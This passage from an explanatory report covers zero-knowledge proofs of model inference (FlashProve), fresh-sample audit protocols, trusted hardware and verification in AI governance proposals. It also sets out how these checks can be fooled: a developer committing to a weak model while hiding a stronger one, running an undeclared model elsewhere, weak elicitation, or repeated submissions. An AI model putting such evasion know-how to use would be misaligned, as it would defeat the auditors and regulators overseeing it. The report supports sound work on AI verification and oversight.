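The speed of 110 tokens a second counts all 1,024 tokens in each request, but in the main test each proof checked only one output token, the one immediately after the prompt. A batch of 24 proofs therefore confirmed 24 output tokens in 223 seconds. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different verification method that shares its name with the Meta model, likewise describes FlashProve's result as 58.8 seconds to prove one next token after a 1,024-token prompt.

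FlashProve can also check every token of a reply with a single proof. According to 智东西, this took no measurably longer, and the researchers checked 39.1 reply tokens a second. Solberg points out that this option applies a looser test. The default mode proves that the token was the model's top choice (greedy decoding), while the whole-reply mode accepts some tokens that were not.

A looser test is useful because the integer model's output sometimes differs from that of the floating-point model that customers use. In one example from Anthropic, the floating-point model gave a boiling time of seven minutes and the integer model gave eight. On two sets of Wikipedia text, the models' top choices differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If tokens in a reply differed independently at the lower rate, the two models would match on an entire 20-token reply only about a quarter of the time. The true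 figure may be higher, since a model often assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in its own replies than to those in someone else's text.

Many services also choose tokens partly at random to vary their replies. FlashProve does not check whether the random choices were fair or whether the provider cut a reply short. Sable checks both, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. FlashProve's limit is 1,024 tokens for the prompt and reply together, which is too short for most long conversations and for models that write out lengthy reasoning before they answer.

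Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* against proving an integer copy of the model. An honest provider will sometimes be unable to produce a proof because the copy and the original disagree, and each failure reveals a little about the hidden computation. Song's system instead checks random samples of the original floating-point computation and allows for rounding errors. At the default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The prototype is also far from practical for large models, since one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

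### What the Lean proofs cover

A mistake in the design of a proof system could let a dishonest provider forge proofs. To reduce this risk, FlashProve's developers proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean and showed that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast verifier, written in C++, gave the same result as the Lean one on every test proof.

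These tests are good evidence that the fast verifier works, but they do not rule out a bug that shows up only on a cleverly forged proof. An auditor with a lot at stake could run the slow verifier as well. Pogorelec adds that Anthropic does not guarantee that the technical report, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

A bug in the prover could leak the company's model weights, though it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim. Lean does not cover the prover's code. The Lean proof of zero knowledge also applies only to requests proved one at a time. The developers have not finished that proof for batches, which give FlashProve its best speeds.

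### The cost of a 600-question test

Suppose an auditor uses the 600 samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a 5-point margin of error, and each sample is a multiple-choice question of 1,024 tokens with a one-token answer. With FlashProve on one H100, the costs would be as follows:

- **Proving:** 25 batches of 24 questions at 223 seconds each take 5,575 seconds, or about 1.6 hours. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is less than $5.
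- **Storage:** 600 proofs of 18.78 MB take up about 11 GB.
- **Checking:** 600 proofs at 17 seconds each take 2.8 hours.

The commitment adds 39 minutes the first time. The auditor could probably check the proofs much faster by running one on each processor thread, since a single thread can check a proof in 21 seconds. Ideally, 24 threads would finish in about nine minutes, if the computer had enough memory.

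At the speed South and colleagues reported for nanoGPT, 600 proofs would take 19 days. Proving time is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to a short multiple-choice test of a large model. However, the score would be the integer model's, and a test that needs long written answers would not fit within 1,024 tokens.

### Proofs of training

Proofs of training have not reached a similar scale. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, describes earlier systems as limited to inference or to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Liang and colleagues' zkLLMPoT tests only the finished model, so it does not prove how the model was trained.

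FlashProve's speed gives a rough idea of how long it would take to prove a full pretraining run. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 would need about 290 years to prove the forward pass over a trillion tokens, and developers now train large models on many trillions. Training also involves a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. If proving time grew in proportion to computation, the total for a trillion tokens would be around 860 years on one H100, or about a month on 10,000 of them.

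If proving had a 72-fold overhead, as in FlashProve's main comparison, proving a training run that cost $100 million would cost about $7 billion. This estimate is probably too low, because FlashProve cannot prove backward passes, and training needs higher precision than inference.

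## Deciding whether a proof is enough for an auditor or a regulator

A proof ties a score to one committed model and one set of questions, but an auditor usually wants to know how the model will perform on new questions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model certified at over 99% accuracy on a test set known in advance can score under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The paper demonstrates this on decision trees and has only preliminary results for neural networks, so nobody knows how large the gap could be for a language model. Better cryptography would not fix the weakness, because it lies in the design of the test. Of the nine published certification schemes the paper reviews, six were at least partly vulnerable.

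### Fresh test data

Luck and colleagues' remedy is a protocol with a strict order:

1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws test cases at random from the population of cases that matter, and sends them to the developer.
3. The developer proves that the committed model meets the standard on those cases.

This order makes the test independent of the model and its training data. The protocol works with any commitment scheme and proof system that have the standard security properties.

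Suppose a regulator wants a model to be wrong at most a fraction t of the time. The auditor tests n randomly sampled cases and passes the model if its measured error rate is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for sampling error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a model that meets the standard fails with probability at most 2exp(−2nδ²), and the same bound applies to the probability that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes. A model with a true error rate between t and t + 2δ may pass or fail.

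With t = 10%, δ = 2 percentage points and 10,000 cases, a model passes if it gets no more than 1,200 wrong. The formula gives 2e⁻⁸, so a model with a true error rate above 14% has at most a 0.07% chance of passing. Halving the margin to 1 point takes 40,000 cases. At the speed and price in the 600-question example, proving 10,000 one-token answers with FlashProve would take about 26 hours on one H100 and cost around $78. Writing 10,000 good new questions would probably cost far more.

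The auditor would also have to keep paying for new questions, because the developer sees them when it runs the model and they are no longer fresh for its next one. Luck and colleagues think a secure audit is unlikely if the test set is public, or if the auditor reuses it after the developer has learned much of it. Repeated attempts are a problem even with fresh data. If a developer could submit 100 models that all had error rates above 14%, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 6.5%. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts or publish the failures.

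The guarantee also covers only the population the auditor samples from. An insurer's auditor can sample recent claims, but there is no agreed population of questions for a general-purpose chatbot. Privacy is even harder to audit. Differential privacy, a guarantee that a model reveals little about any one training record, depends on data that the developer chooses, so the auditor cannot check it by drawing a fresh sample. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, but leave the details to future work.

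In this protocol, the developer has to trust the auditor to draw the cases honestly. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in fairness audits with a cryptographic coin toss. Both sides contribute to the random numbers and neither can control the result, so neither can rig the test data. The developer can complete the whole audit before release, without data from real users, whereas some earlier fairness audits that resisted cheating needed continuous checks with users after release. For 10,000 cases with 10 features each and a model made of 100 small decision trees, the proof took 42 seconds to make and 2 seconds to check.

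Fairness audits need larger samples than accuracy audits because they compare groups. If a minority group makes up 5% of 10,000 cases, the auditor has only 500 cases from that group. At the confidence level used in the accuracy example, the margin of error for that group would be about 9 points instead of 2.

### Trusted hardware, re-running and statistical checks

An auditor can also use other methods to check which model produced an answer. These generally take less computation than a zero-knowledge proof but require the auditor to trust a machine or a reference copy.

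| Method | What the auditor must trust | What the developer reveals | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and the verifier's code | The agreed outputs and, in many systems, the architecture | About 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time with FlashProve |
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker, its secret keys and its physical security | The agreed results | Suitable chips and protection against tampering |
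| Re-running a sample | The machine that repeats the work, and the logs | The weights and logged requests, to that machine only | One extra run for each sampled answer |
| Statistical check | The reference copy and the threshold for a match | The weights, to whoever runs the reference copy | Little computing, but small changes are easy to miss |

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a workshop held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, warns that current trusted execution environments offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks. These environments are also generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed using trusted execution environments when countries evaluate each other's models, but doubted that existing chips could withstand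 attacks by a well-resourced state.

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, trusted hardware can keep the test secret from the developer. With a proof, the developer has to see the questions to prove its model's answers, but a sealed chip can run the auditor's test on the developer's model without revealing either one to the other side. This would make it easier to reuse a test set, and it matters for tests of dangerous knowledge, where the questions may be sensitive.

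Re-running the model requires a secure log of requests and answers, and a machine that both sides trust with the weights. Scher and Thiergart call such a machine "a tall order" for rival states. A company and a domestic auditor should find it easier to arrange, because they could use a computer on the company's premises.

GPU rounding causes problems for both re-running and exact proofs. A GPU stores a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums among many threads, which may finish in a different order each time. The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rest of the reply can then differ too.

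A circuit's constraints either hold exactly or fail, so small rounding differences are enough to break a proof. Integers add up to the same total in any order, which is one reason many provers use an integer copy of the model. Developers can also force GPUs to add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slows training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. But one common way of splitting larger models across chips loses 64% to 89% of its communication bandwidth with current deterministic settings.

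Statistical checks like that of Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting small differences, but this tolerance can let a provider use a lower-precision copy undetected. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose another sampling-based check, arguing that full proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. FlashProve is now faster than that for short requests, but few providers would accept its overhead on all their traffic, so lighter checks are still useful.

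### The place of these proofs in governance proposals

In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) listed verifiable audits and the verification of model properties among the field's unsolved problems, without claiming that they could be solved. They argued that officials often lack the information to decide when to intervene and the technical tools to carry out their policies.

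A year later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how states could check each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They recommend six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They do not include zero-knowledge proofs. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues put the overhead for training at about 500,000 times and objected that the proofs would expose the model's architecture. FlashProve does not change that judgement, because it proves only inference.

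In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing inference. Most existing rules use the amount of computing power in training to decide which models to regulate, but a model can become more capable after training if it gets more time to reason or better tools. Ansari rates zero-knowledge proofs as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years away, because they had worked only for small models and their overhead was orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. He rates trusted execution environments as "near-term", or two to three years away, although none of the four major providers surveyed offered them through its model service. None of the four cryptographically signed evaluation results either.

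That rating dates from September 2026, two months before FlashProve. The point about small models is now out of date, but the point about overhead still holds if every answer needs a proof, as Ansari assumes. An audit needs proofs for only a sample of answers, so the rating is too pessimistic for audits. FlashProve is still a prototype, though, not a finished product that a regulator could order companies to buy.

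Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the most ambitious case, arguing that developers could prove facts about the training of frontier models within about 36 months. They point out that legal thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act, rely on developers' own reports. Special verification chips would take six to ten years and would depend on a handful of manufacturers, which rival states might not trust. Their design keeps costs down by proving only a sample of the training:

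1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model and procedure.
2. During training, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network separately hash the data that passes between machines.
3. The auditor picks steps to check. The developer recomputes them and proves that the results match the hashes and the committed procedure.

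Without the network devices, a developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never took place. The proof checks the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, and the private description keeps the architecture secret, which would answer Baker and colleagues' objection. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, not including the cost of making the proofs.

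These are projections for a system that nobody has built, and the paper lists 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, which follows pretraining) or training across several data centers. It therefore could not verify a model like Llama 4 Maverick. FlashProve suggests that a determined engineering effort can quickly reduce the overhead of proving, but it is not direct evidence for the 36-month estimate.

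### Approved models and limits on capability

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with pacing requirements, which are rules that slow the development of the most capable models. In the simplest use, an auditor would sign a commitment to a model's weights after the model passes its safety tests, and the developer would later prove that selected answers came from that model. According to Pogorelec, a checker using FlashProve needs only a 6.5 MB commitment and one proof per request. Any change to the weights would require a new commitment, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need new tests.

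Developers also have reason to want proof of which model is running, because it could reveal that an intruder or a dishonest employee had replaced the model or altered its replies. The AViD report describes this kind of proof as technically feasible and commercially useful, which makes it a more likely starting point than proof of training.

Proving compliance with a limit on capability would be harder. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later stages of training. Laboratories would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A developer could in principle commit to its pretrained model and prove its loss on text that an auditor chooses.

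Such a limit reverses the usual incentive, because the developer now wants its model to look weak. It could commit to a poor model and hide a better one, and the proof would still be valid. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different abilities.

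### Audit duties and the limits of proofs

New audit duties will soon give regulators a reason to decide what evidence they want. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies had agreed under its Accord on Super Intelligence to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor with access to a company's systems could hash the deployed weights directly, so a proof would be most useful between visits or for convincing people without that access.

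*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) puts more emphasis on access. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of development. In an earlier essay, he said embedded evaluators should have access similar to employees'. They could ask why the company ran one test and skipped another, which no proof of inference can explain.

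A proof that a model got a certain score doesn't show that the test was done well. This matters most for elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full abilities. In a test of whether a model could help build a weapon, a low score suits the developer, which may have little reason to try hard. Poor prompts, missing tools or a weak harness can produce a low score that the developer can honestly prove. Many tests of dangerous abilities also require long sessions with tools that exceed FlashProve's token limit.

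Some developers present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Proofs can support individual facts in the argument, such as a test score, but someone still has to judge whether those facts justify the conclusion. Baker and colleagues argue that even if a state can verify that a model scored below a limit on a risk test, it needs a separate analysis to show that the limit addresses the danger. Scher and Thiergart write that evaluations cannot yet reliably measure many important properties.

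A proof also covers only the models and chips that the developer declares. A company could prove every answer from its approved model while running a more powerful one in another building. Baker and colleagues say that to rule this out, inspectors would have to account for the use of all known AI data centers and look for hidden ones. Power sensors could help at known sites by showing whether the declared work explains the electricity use. To find hidden sites, inspectors would need intelligence work or whistleblowers. Whistleblower programs could start soon because they need no new technology, but their success would depend on how many employees knew about the violation and how loyal they were.
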